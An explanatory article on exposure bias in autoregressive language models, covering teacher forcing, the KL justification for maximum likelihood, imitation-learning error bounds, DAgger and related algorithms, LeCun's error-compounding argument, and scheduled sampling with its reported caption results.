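# Exposure bias in sequence models and recovery from off-distribution prefixes in language models

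## What does a language model see in training that it does not see when it writes?

Developers usually train a language model to continue text that people wrote, but when the model writes, it must continue its own text. Exposure bias is the harm, if any, that this difference does to the output. It may affect any model that produces text or other sequences one step at a time. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) defined the term in work on summaries, translations and image captions. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the same discrepancy. Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older design that takes in one word at a time. Today's large language models have a different design, but developers still train them to continue text that people wrote.

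### Tokens, prefixes and teacher forcing

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The captioning model of Bengio and colleagues had a vocabulary of 8,857 words. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Special tokens mark the start and end of a text. The start token gives the model something to condition on when it predicts the first word.

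Given a prefix (the text before the next token), a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again.

The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$:

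$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters and $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$. Any distribution over texts can be factored this way, so the step-by-step form loses no generality. It also makes the problem manageable, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about $10^{53}$ sequences of length ten, far too many to store a probability for each in a table.

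Training by maximum likelihood looks for the parameters that make the training texts as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the negative log-likelihood, averaged over texts from the data distribution $P$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

A true token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

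Every prefix in this formula comes from the training text rather than from the model's own output. This method is called teacher forcing, and later papers usually trace it to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. It is simple, and it is also efficient because the whole text exists before training starts. A transformer (the design of most current language models) can therefore compute its predictions at all positions in parallel, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call the method the "implicit standard" for such models. The same loss is used in pre-training on large bodies of text and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training on chosen example answers. In SFT the sum runs only over the tokens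 of the answer.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She opened the door slowly", and the model gets the fourth word wrong when it writes.

| Step | Prefix in training | Token the loss scores | Prefix in generation | Token the model draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | She | (start) | She |
| 2 | She | opened | She | opened |
| 3 | She opened | the | She opened | the |
| 4 | She opened the | door | She opened the | the |
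| 5 | She opened the door | slowly | She opened the the | ? |

In training, favoring a second "the" at step 4 raises the loss only at that step, because the prefix at step 5 is "She opened the door" whatever the model predicted. If the model writes the second "the" during generation, it stays in the prefix for every later step. Unless some training text contains "She opened the the", the training loss has no term for what should come next.

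The gap is even wider when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts training, which checks each token of the reasoning after a true prefix, with the final test, in which the model writes all of the reasoning itself and only the answer is checked.

### Three claims under one name

Ranzato and colleagues gave the name "exposure bias" to the discrepancy between what a model sees in training and what it sees when it writes. One sentence earlier, they had asserted that errors "will quickly accumulate", and much of the later literature treats the discrepancy and the accumulation of errors together. At least three claims are involved, and they need different evidence.

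The mismatch claim is that the prefixes a model writes have a different distribution from the prefixes in its training text. This is true of any model that does not exactly reproduce the distribution of its training text, so it doesn't need to be tested by experiment.

The harm claim goes further: the model's predictions are worse after its own prefixes than after true ones, and the output suffers for it. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, turn this into a number. They study a student model that learns to copy a teacher model, and define

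$$\mathrm{EB}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_T}[\ell(s)]$$

where $s$ is a prefix, $d_\theta$ the distribution of prefixes that the student $\pi_\theta$ writes, $d_T$ the distribution of prefixes that the teacher writes, and $\ell(s)$ the distance between the two models' next-token probabilities after $s$. Nothing in the definition forces the result to be large, or even positive. It has to come from measurement.

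The growth claim is that the damage per token rises as the text gets longer, because a bad token makes the prefix less like the training text, which makes another bad token more likely. A rising count of errors does not establish this claim, because a longer text has more chances for a first error even if errors do no further damage.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) separated harm from growth before measuring either. Mismatch, harm and growth are distinct claims, and each can be true without the next. A model might often meet odd prefixes and still predict well after them, or its predictions might be worse by a small, constant amount at every token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) still combines the claims. Its short section on exposure bias moves from a changed distribution of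 prefixes to faster-than-linear growth of errors and then to "total logical collapse". The term "exposure bias" is clearest when it refers only to the harm, with the mismatch as its supposed cause and the growth as a separate question.

### A perfect fit would leave no mismatch

Teacher forcing can look like an oversight that somebody should have corrected long ago. It has a good justification, though, which starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the data distribution $P$ and the model $p_\theta$, both taken over whole texts,

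$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log p_\theta(x)] - H(P)$$

The last term, $H(P) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log P(x)]$, is the entropy of the data, that is, how unpredictable text is in itself. By the chain rule, the term before it is the teacher-forcing loss. Hence

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(P)$$

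Training cannot change the data entropy $H(P)$, so lowering the teacher-forcing loss is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence between data and model, as Huszár (2015) points out in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*. Although the loss scores one token at a time, always after a true prefix, it measures the model's fit over whole texts.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A model that reached zero would write prefixes with exactly the frequencies of the data, so there would be no mismatch. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) note in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that if every next-token probability is exact, sampling tokens one by one from the model is the same as sampling a text from the data.

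Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that training on true prefixes follows directly from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, rather than being a separate design decision. As long as likelihood is the only goal, there is no reason to replace those prefixes with the model's own text. Schmidt called teacher forcing the cause, "if any", and exposure bias the symptom, and concluded that the complaint is really about generalization, meaning how well the model does on text it was not trained on, by some standard other than likelihood that critics usually leave unstated. That seems right, but it changes the question from why training uses the wrong prefixes to what an imperfect model does with the prefixes it writes. The second question still needs an answer because every real model is imperfect. Training text is finite, the model has limited capacity and the optimization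 stops short. Small gaps between the model and the true distribution also accumulate, since the KL over a whole text is the sum of the expected gaps at its tokens. With natural logarithms, a gap of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a thousand tokens, so the two distributions can still differ a lot over a whole text.

Researchers disagree about where the imperfection comes from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes the observed error growth to problems with architecture, data or optimization that make a good fit difficult, not to a basic limit of next-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing may itself prevent a good fit. In their example, several paths lead out from one starting point in a graph, and the model must write down the path that ends at a given goal. After the first step, a model given the correct prefix can find each next node by looking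 up a single edge, so it learns the lookup instead of the planning that the first step requires. Transformers failed on this task even when tested on new examples of the same kind they had trained on. This failure comes from teacher forcing but is not exposure bias, because the model already predicts the first step badly, before it has written anything that could mislead it.

### The vocabulary of imitation learning

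Researchers in control and reinforcement learning had encountered this discrepancy before 2015, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged. Much of the useful vocabulary for it comes from imitation learning, the study of how a machine can learn to act by copying someone else's choices.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in each state. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022), the language model is the policy, the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and adding that token to the end of the prefix gives the new state. The expert, or teacher, is the person, program or stronger model whose choices the student, the model being trained, learns from. A rollout is a complete sequence that a policy produces by acting on its own earlier choices. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon, written $T$ or $H$.

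Behavior cloning is supervised learning on the states that the expert visited. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss. Training is on-policy when the student generated the prefixes and off-policy otherwise, so teacher forcing on human text is off-policy, as is SFT on a stronger model's answers.

Whether the expert that a model imitates can be consulted during training has large practical consequences. The experts behind a pre-training corpus are the people who wrote it, and they left only their texts, so nobody can ask them how they would have continued after "She opened the the". In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model, the teacher can supply next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one in which the student has just made an error.

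This difference determines which direction of KL can be used. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, averages over outcomes drawn from the data or teacher $P$, while the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, averages over outcomes drawn from the student $Q$. Suppose only two words can follow "She opened the", and the teacher gives "door" a probability of 0.9 and "window" 0.1. A narrow student gives "window" a probability close to 0, and a broad student gives it more than 0.1.

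| | door | window | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Broad student | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

For the narrow student the forward KL is $0.9\log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.001) \approx 0.37$, and the second term, from the neglected window, dominates. Forward KL is therefore lower for the broad student, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. If the narrow student gave the window zero probability, its forward KL would be infinite, but its reverse KL would still be only about 0.11.

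Forward and reverse KL are both zero when a student model copies its target perfectly, so the choice between them matters only when the copy is imperfect. Huszár used the difference to explain why models trained by maximum likelihood sometimes write strings that no person would. Forward KL, which maximum likelihood minimizes, penalizes a model heavily for missing anything in the data and more lightly for spreading some probability over nonsense. Huszár thought reverse KL better described what readers want but was not a practical training goal, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which a teacher model can supply but a corpus cannot.

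The direction of the KL divergence is also connected to where the prefixes come from. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) write forward and reverse KL for whole responses as sums over tokens. The prefixes come from the teacher in the forward sum and from the student in the reverse sum, so reverse KL over whole sequences is on-policy by definition. Zhao and colleagues add that the two choices are independent at the level of single tokens, so either direction can be computed on either kind of prefix.

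### What counts as an off-distribution prefix

An off-distribution prefix is one of a kind that would be rare or absent in the training text. Its exact wording need not appear there, since long texts seldom repeat each other and almost every long prefix is new. A clean paragraph by a model can be new but ordinary, and a slip or repeated word doesn't necessarily make a prefix off-distribution, because human text contains them too. Off-distribution also differs from off-policy. A teacher's polished answer is off-policy for the student but may be typical of the student's training text.

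Off-distribution prefixes reach a model in several ways. The model may write one itself, for example by making a mistake in a calculation or repeating a phrase. Only this case is exposure bias in the strict sense. A user may supply one by misspelling heavily, mixing languages or pasting in a damaged file. Someone, such as a developer, may also write the opening of a reply for the model to continue, or alter an earlier reply. A perfect fit to the data would prevent only the first case. A perfect model would never write a prefix that has probability zero in the data, but a user could still type one, and the loss does not constrain the model's predictions after such a prefix.

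Experimenters use the same freedom. For example, He and colleagues gave their model real article text, text it had written, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. When experimenters plant an error, they know exactly what is wrong and where. They can then see how a model continues after a given mistake, but the harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the model makes that mistake unprompted.

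## Why might one wrong step spoil the rest, and how does DAgger prevent it?

The claim that one error makes the next more likely has its classical form in imitation learning. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) with a self-driving car that learns to stop at a yellow light by copying a human driver. In the driver's recordings, the previous action nearly always predicts the next one, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, and the car learns to rely on this pattern. When it brakes once by mistake on the road, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and the car, which has not learned how to recover, keeps braking.

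### Where the quadratic cost comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much such errors can cost. Suppose a student acts for $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Behavior cloning tries to make this error rate small. If $J(\pi)$ is the student's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

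$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof is short if the expert always makes the same choice in the same state. Until its first error, the student visits the states the expert would visit, so its chance of making that error at a given step is at most its error rate on the expert's states at that step. These rates add up to $T\epsilon$ over all $T$ steps. After the first error, the student may reach states that its training never covered, so the proof uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\epsilon$, with one factor of $T$ from the number of steps where the first error can occur and the other from the number of steps it can spoil.

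Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version with a constant error rate. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the student is completely lost from then on, it loses $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 37 steps. If a student with the same error rate recovers immediately after each error, it loses only the steps on which it errs, or $T\epsilon = 1$ step on average.

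| Steps $T$ | Chance of no error | Steps lost, immediate recovery | Steps lost, no recovery | Bound $T^2\epsilon$, capped at $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

Without recovery, going from 10 steps to 20 makes the loss almost four times as large, as a quadratic law predicts. The growth slows later because the loss cannot exceed $T$ steps. At $T = 100$ the bound has already reached that maximum, so it is informative only while $T\epsilon$ is below 1.

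The bound cannot be improved in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The student errs at rate $\epsilon$ when the previous item is correct, but on its own output it makes an expected

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

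mistakes, which is about 29 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. The same count arises if every item has two possible values and each slip reverses all later answers until another slip happens to reverse them back.

These are worst cases, though, and need not occur in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth, behavior cloning would copy the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The example works only because it assumes a student that errs at rate $\epsilon$. Spencer and colleagues trained plain behavior cloning on 25 expert demonstrations for each of seven standard control tasks, and on most of them it scored within the expert's margin of error. They concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real driving. The choice of loss also matters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You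 Need?* proves that the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

A better-known argument about language models looks similar. Yann LeCun, a deep learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, told a Harvard audience that language models which write one token after another are "doomed". The slides of that lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), define $e$ as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

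$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun added that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the formula gives a 37% chance of success. (The match with the 37 lost steps above is a coincidence; the two shares nearly agree whenever the error rate times the length equals 1.) Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success falls to half at about 70 tokens for $e = 1\%$ and about 700 for $e = 0.1\%$.

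LeCun's formula accounts only for the chances of a first error, so it would hold equally for a model that predicted just as well after its own prefixes as after human ones. It therefore does not describe exposure bias, and it is not a version of the quadratic bound. It is alarming because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers.

LeCun concedes that independence is a strong assumption, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and the news site PPC Land reports that slides for a 2025 seminar at New York University state it openly. The formula can in fact do without it. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ is the fatal one, given that every earlier token was fine. The chain rule then gives

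$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

with no assumption at all. Exponential decay follows if $e_t$ stays near a constant, and the average error rate per token cannot establish that. Imagine a model that gets every token wrong in 1% of its answers and no token wrong in the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, yet 99% of its answers are entirely correct at any length.

Real errors are less extreme, but there are reasons to expect them to be uneven. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats a wrong token as the result of an internal error that has grown past a threshold, and expects these internal errors to be correlated because the model processes every token with the same fixed matrices. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while grammar and context make the others nearly certain. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, the formula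 becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have an error rate of practically zero. The chance of a correct answer is then 82%, against 0.004% if all 1,000 had a 1% error rate. Concentrating the errors in key tokens helps with long texts only if key tokens become rarer as the text grows. If one token in fifty is a key token at every length, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, but fifty times more slowly.

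The assumption of no recovery is harder to see because it is part of the definition of $e$. A token counts as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. If "correct" means that the text contains no false statements, the model can't recover from any mistake. If it means that the final result is right, a wrong sum that the model corrects two lines later doesn't count as an error. In that case $e$ may be far smaller than the rate at which the model makes mistakes, and neither rate can be inferred from the other.

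Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a process in which the model is either on track or off track and can recover. If its chance of leaving the track at each step is $e$ and its chance of returning is $r$, the share of steps spent off track settles at $e/(e+r)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, that is just under 5%, however long the text. With $r = 0$, the share climbs toward 100% as the text gets longer. A program that checks each step of a proof and sends the model back when a step is invalid would raise $r$, so Miranda argues that the useful comparison is between models with and without such a checker.

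Lex Fridman raised a similar objection in the interview, asking LeCun whether the truth in the training data might help a model return to correct output after an error. LeCun replied that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that far more possible prompts lie outside the training data. That may be true, but it concerns unfamiliar prompts rather than output length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes mid-text self-correction as routine in modern models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors can only accumulate. The algebra in LeCun's formula is right, but whether the formula predicts how a given model behaves depends on how often that model recovers, which has to be measured.

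### How DAgger works

If the trouble is that the student never learned what to do after its own mistakes, the obvious remedy is to collect those situations and ask the expert about them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs in rounds:

1. In the first round the expert performs the task, and a first student trains on the recordings.
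2. In round $i$ a mixture of expert and student performs the task, $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. The weight $\beta_i$ is the probability that the expert chooses the action. Otherwise the current student $\hat\pi_i$ chooses.
3. For every state $s$ that the mixture visits, the expert states what it would do there, $\pi^*(s)$. The pair goes into the data even if the student chose a different action and the rollout continued from that.
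4. The new pairs join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. A new student trains on the whole collection, and the next round begins.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever student performed best in validation. The training in step 5 is ordinary supervised learning and differs from behavior cloning only in where the states come from.

The weight $\beta_i$ gives the expert a share of the actions because early students are bad. Acting alone, they would reach states that a better student would never see, and labels for those states are mostly wasted. The theory requires the expert's share to shrink so that its average over the rounds approaches zero. It can fall geometrically, for example by half each round. In the simplest version, it is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the student acts alone from round two.

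Keeping the old data is what makes the guarantee possible. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a problem in online learning, where a learner must choose a policy, then finds out its loss, then chooses again. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be how much policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert on the states visited in round $i$. The learner's regret is the difference between the average loss it incurred and the average loss of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this below a quantity $\gamma_N$ that goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows:

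$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N$$

Retraining on everything collected so far is an algorithm called "follow the leader", which is known to be no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upward like a bowl.

In the simple version of DAgger, the student acts alone after the first round, so $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is then the student's error on the states it reached by its own actions, which is the error that matters in use. If $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best policy in hindsight, the students' average error is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and at least one student must do as well as the average. Ross and colleagues show that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, some student's error on its own states is at most $\epsilon_N$ plus a term of order $1/T$.

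DAgger's guarantee has two limitations. The error $\epsilon_N$ covers all the states collected over the rounds, including those the student reaches by mistake, so it can be larger than the $\epsilon$ that behavior cloning achieves on the states the expert visits. It stays large if the student is too simple to imitate the expert's recoveries. The theorem also assumes strong convexity, which holds for the simple linear models in the 2011 experiments but not for neural networks. For language models, the theorem therefore gives a reason to expect DAgger to work but doesn't prove that it will.

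### Why recoverability matters

A low error rate on the student's own states does not yet mean a low cost, because a single error may be expensive. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A student with error rate $\epsilon$ on its own states then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The proof compares rollouts in which the student hands control to the expert at different times. For example, the student might act for 60 steps and the expert for the remaining 40, or the student for 59 and the expert for 41. These two rollouts differ only in who chooses the action at step 60. If the student and expert disagree there, the cost rises by at most $u$. Adding up these increases, from a rollout that is entirely the expert's to one that is entirely the student's, bounds the total increase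 by $u$ times the expected number of disagreements, $T\epsilon$.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* calls the same quantity the recoverability parameter and writes it $\mu$, with rewards in place of costs:

$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\left(Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,\pi_h^*(x)) - Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,a)\right)_+$$

Here $Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,a)$ is the reward still to come after action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$, if the expert acts from then on, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. If $\mu$ is small, the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss of reward.

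Spencer and colleagues compare three small environments in which one state is free and every other state costs 1 per step. These are the largest costs, up to constant factors, for a student whose errors cannot be trained away:

| How long the expert needs to get back | Behavior cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One step | $T^2\epsilon$ | $T\epsilon$ |
| $k$ steps | $T^2\epsilon$ | $kT\epsilon$ |
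| Never | $T^2\epsilon$ | $T^2\epsilon$ |

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, DAgger's total loss is on the order of 1 if recovery takes one step and 5 if it takes five. In the top row, recovery takes only one step, but behavior cloning's total loss can still grow quadratically with the number of steps because the student has never seen the expert take that recovery step. In the bottom row, even the expert cannot recover, so it has nothing useful to teach the student after the error.

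For the same reason, DAgger offers no improvement in the worst case over all tasks. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in that case, even if it can query the expert at every state it visits. Writing involves both recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes, since an author can correct a false sentence in a draft with the next sentence but can't fix a wrong final answer after submitting it.

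### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with supervised training on the expert's states and with two earlier iterative methods. The older of the two is SEARN, from *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009). It was designed for outputs with many connected parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word of a sentence.

SEARN starts with a policy that uses the correct labels to choose the best next action. In each round, it runs the current policy over the training data. At each state, it tries every possible action, lets the current policy finish the output, and records how much worse the result is than with the best action. It then trains a classifier on these differences and mixes it at random with the old policy, so the policy gradually depends less on the correct labels. SMILe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, also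 mixes old and new policies at random but trains each new one to copy the expert.

The first test was Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A human expert supplied the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen, adjusting its steering five times a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

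With supervised training, performance did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because its random mixture sometimes picked a bad policy. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The score was the distance Mario covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Supervised training stalled again because the student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed against one. DAgger collected those situations, and the student learned to escape them.

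DAgger reached 2,980 when the student acted alone after the first round and 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round, ahead of SMILe and every setting of SEARN. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the expert got Mario out of places where the early students would otherwise have kept collecting the same useless state. But too much help slowed learning. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, progress was much slower and had not finished after 20 rounds.

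Handwriting recognition is the closest of the three to language modeling. The dataset contained about 6,600 words, or 52,000 characters. The student predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using its prediction for the previous letter as an input when predicting the next.

| Training | Characters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| Previous letter always the true one | 83.6% |
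| DAgger | 85.5% |

The middle row is teacher forcing. DAgger made about an eighth fewer errors than teacher forcing, a far smaller gain than in the games. Only a small part of the input in this task depends on earlier guesses, because the image of the current letter is always correct. With its best settings, SEARN did about as well as DAgger.

All three tests used simple classifiers or linear controllers, and inputs with limited context. They show that supervised training can fail as the theory describes and that labels on the student's own states can fix the problem, but they cannot show how often a large language model fails this way.

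### When agreement is the wrong goal

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong for a car learning to drive near a cliff. If the car drives off the cliff, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is easy to imitate. A car that drives off immediately may therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

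AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), a variant of DAgger, measures the cost of each action. The student acts up to a randomly chosen moment and then tries some action. The expert takes over until the end, and the algorithm records the total cost from that action on. The next student trains on all these records to choose low-cost actions. SEARN also weighs actions by their consequences, but in its original form the current policy, not the expert, finishes the rollout.

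AggreVaTe has its own weakness because it scores an action by how well the expert would do afterwards. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road along a cliff and a longer, safe one. Only the expert can drive the short road, but because the expert would do well on it, the short road scores better. The student therefore learns to take it and eventually falls.

### An expert who can answer anywhere

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any state the student reaches, round after round. This is often impractical for a human. Spencer and colleagues note that the person has to give quick corrections without seeing them take effect, because the student is still in control. The Mario planner could do it in any state because it had access to the game's internal state. AggreVaTe also requires the expert to be able to take over from the student's state and finish the task.

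In the handwriting task, the labels served as the expert. If the student misreads the second letter of a word, the correct third letter is still the one in the dataset. But in ordinary text, the author's next word may not fit what the student wrote. A teacher model can take the author's place, which makes DAgger possible for language-model agents, but every query takes computation, and the answers are only as good as the teacher's ability to continue from the student's mistakes.

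## What does scheduled sampling do, and does it teach the right thing?

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, adapts the idea behind DAgger to ordinary text, where there is no expert to ask. It replaces some tokens in the training prefixes with the model's own, but still trains the model to predict the next token of the original text.

### A coin flip for every token

Training goes through the data in small batches. During batch $i$, the program flips a weighted coin for every token and builds a mixed prefix $\tilde x$:

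$$\tilde x_t = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{with probability } \epsilon_i \\ \hat x_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon_i \end{cases}$$

The token $\hat x_t$ is the model's own, predicted from the mixed prefix so far. It can be a random draw or the most probable token. The loss is the usual one with the mixed prefix in place of the true one:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde x_{<t})$$

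Here $\epsilon_i$ is the probability of keeping a true token, not the error rate $\epsilon$ in the imitation-learning bounds. The method is teacher forcing at $\epsilon_i = 1$, while at $\epsilon_i = 0$ the model receives only its own tokens as input, as it does when it generates text.

The target $x_t$ always comes from the training text. Suppose the text is "She opened the door slowly" and the coin flip replaces "door" with the model's sample, a second "the". The prefix at step 5 is now "She opened the the", but the target is still "slowly". The model gets practice with a damaged prefix, but a careful writer probably wouldn't continue it with "slowly".

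The schedule lowers $\epsilon_i$ as training goes on. An untrained model's tokens are close to random and would slow learning down, so true tokens dominate at first. Bengio and colleagues give three schedules, each with its own constants:

- linear decay, $\epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon_{\min},\, k - ci)$
- exponential decay, $\epsilon_i = k^i$ with $k < 1$
- inverse sigmoid decay, $\epsilon_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$ with $k \ge 1$

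With the example constants below, all three reach about one half at batch 7,000 but take different routes.

| Batch | Linear ($k=1$, $c=1/14{,}000$) | Exponential ($k=0.9999$) | Inverse sigmoid ($k=1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 3,500 | 75% | 70% | 97% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 10,500 | 25% | 35% | 3% |
| 14,000 | 0% | 25% | 0.1% |

The inverse sigmoid schedule gives the model a long period of nearly pure teacher forcing, then a quick shift to the model's own tokens. Bengio and colleagues used it for captions and parsing, and used the linear schedule for speech. They also tried a single coin flip per sequence, which did as badly as using only the model's tokens from the start. They suspected this was because one bad token led to another early in training.

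### Captions, parse trees and speech

The captioning model was a small recurrent network trained on 75,000 images with five human captions each. The scores below come from 5,000 other images. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how much the wording of the model's captions overlaps with that of the human captions, and higher is better.

| Prefixes in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| True tokens only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
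| True tokens only, with dropout | 28.1 | 87.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, uniformly random replacements | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Model's own tokens only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

An entry that used scheduled sampling also ranked first in the 2015 captioning challenge on the same image collection, MSCOCO.

The row with random replacements is a control for regularization, meaning any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A random word in the prefix is not a mistake the model would make, so it cannot prepare the model for its own mistakes and can only discourage it from relying on the previous word. This noise alone produced 0.4 of the 1.8 points gained in BLEU-4 and 1.4 of the 2.6 gained in CIDEr, so roughly a fifth to a half of the improvement had little to do with the mismatch that scheduled sampling was meant to repair. The split is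 rough because Bengio and colleagues give no margins of error. Dropout, a regularizer that switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered both scores.

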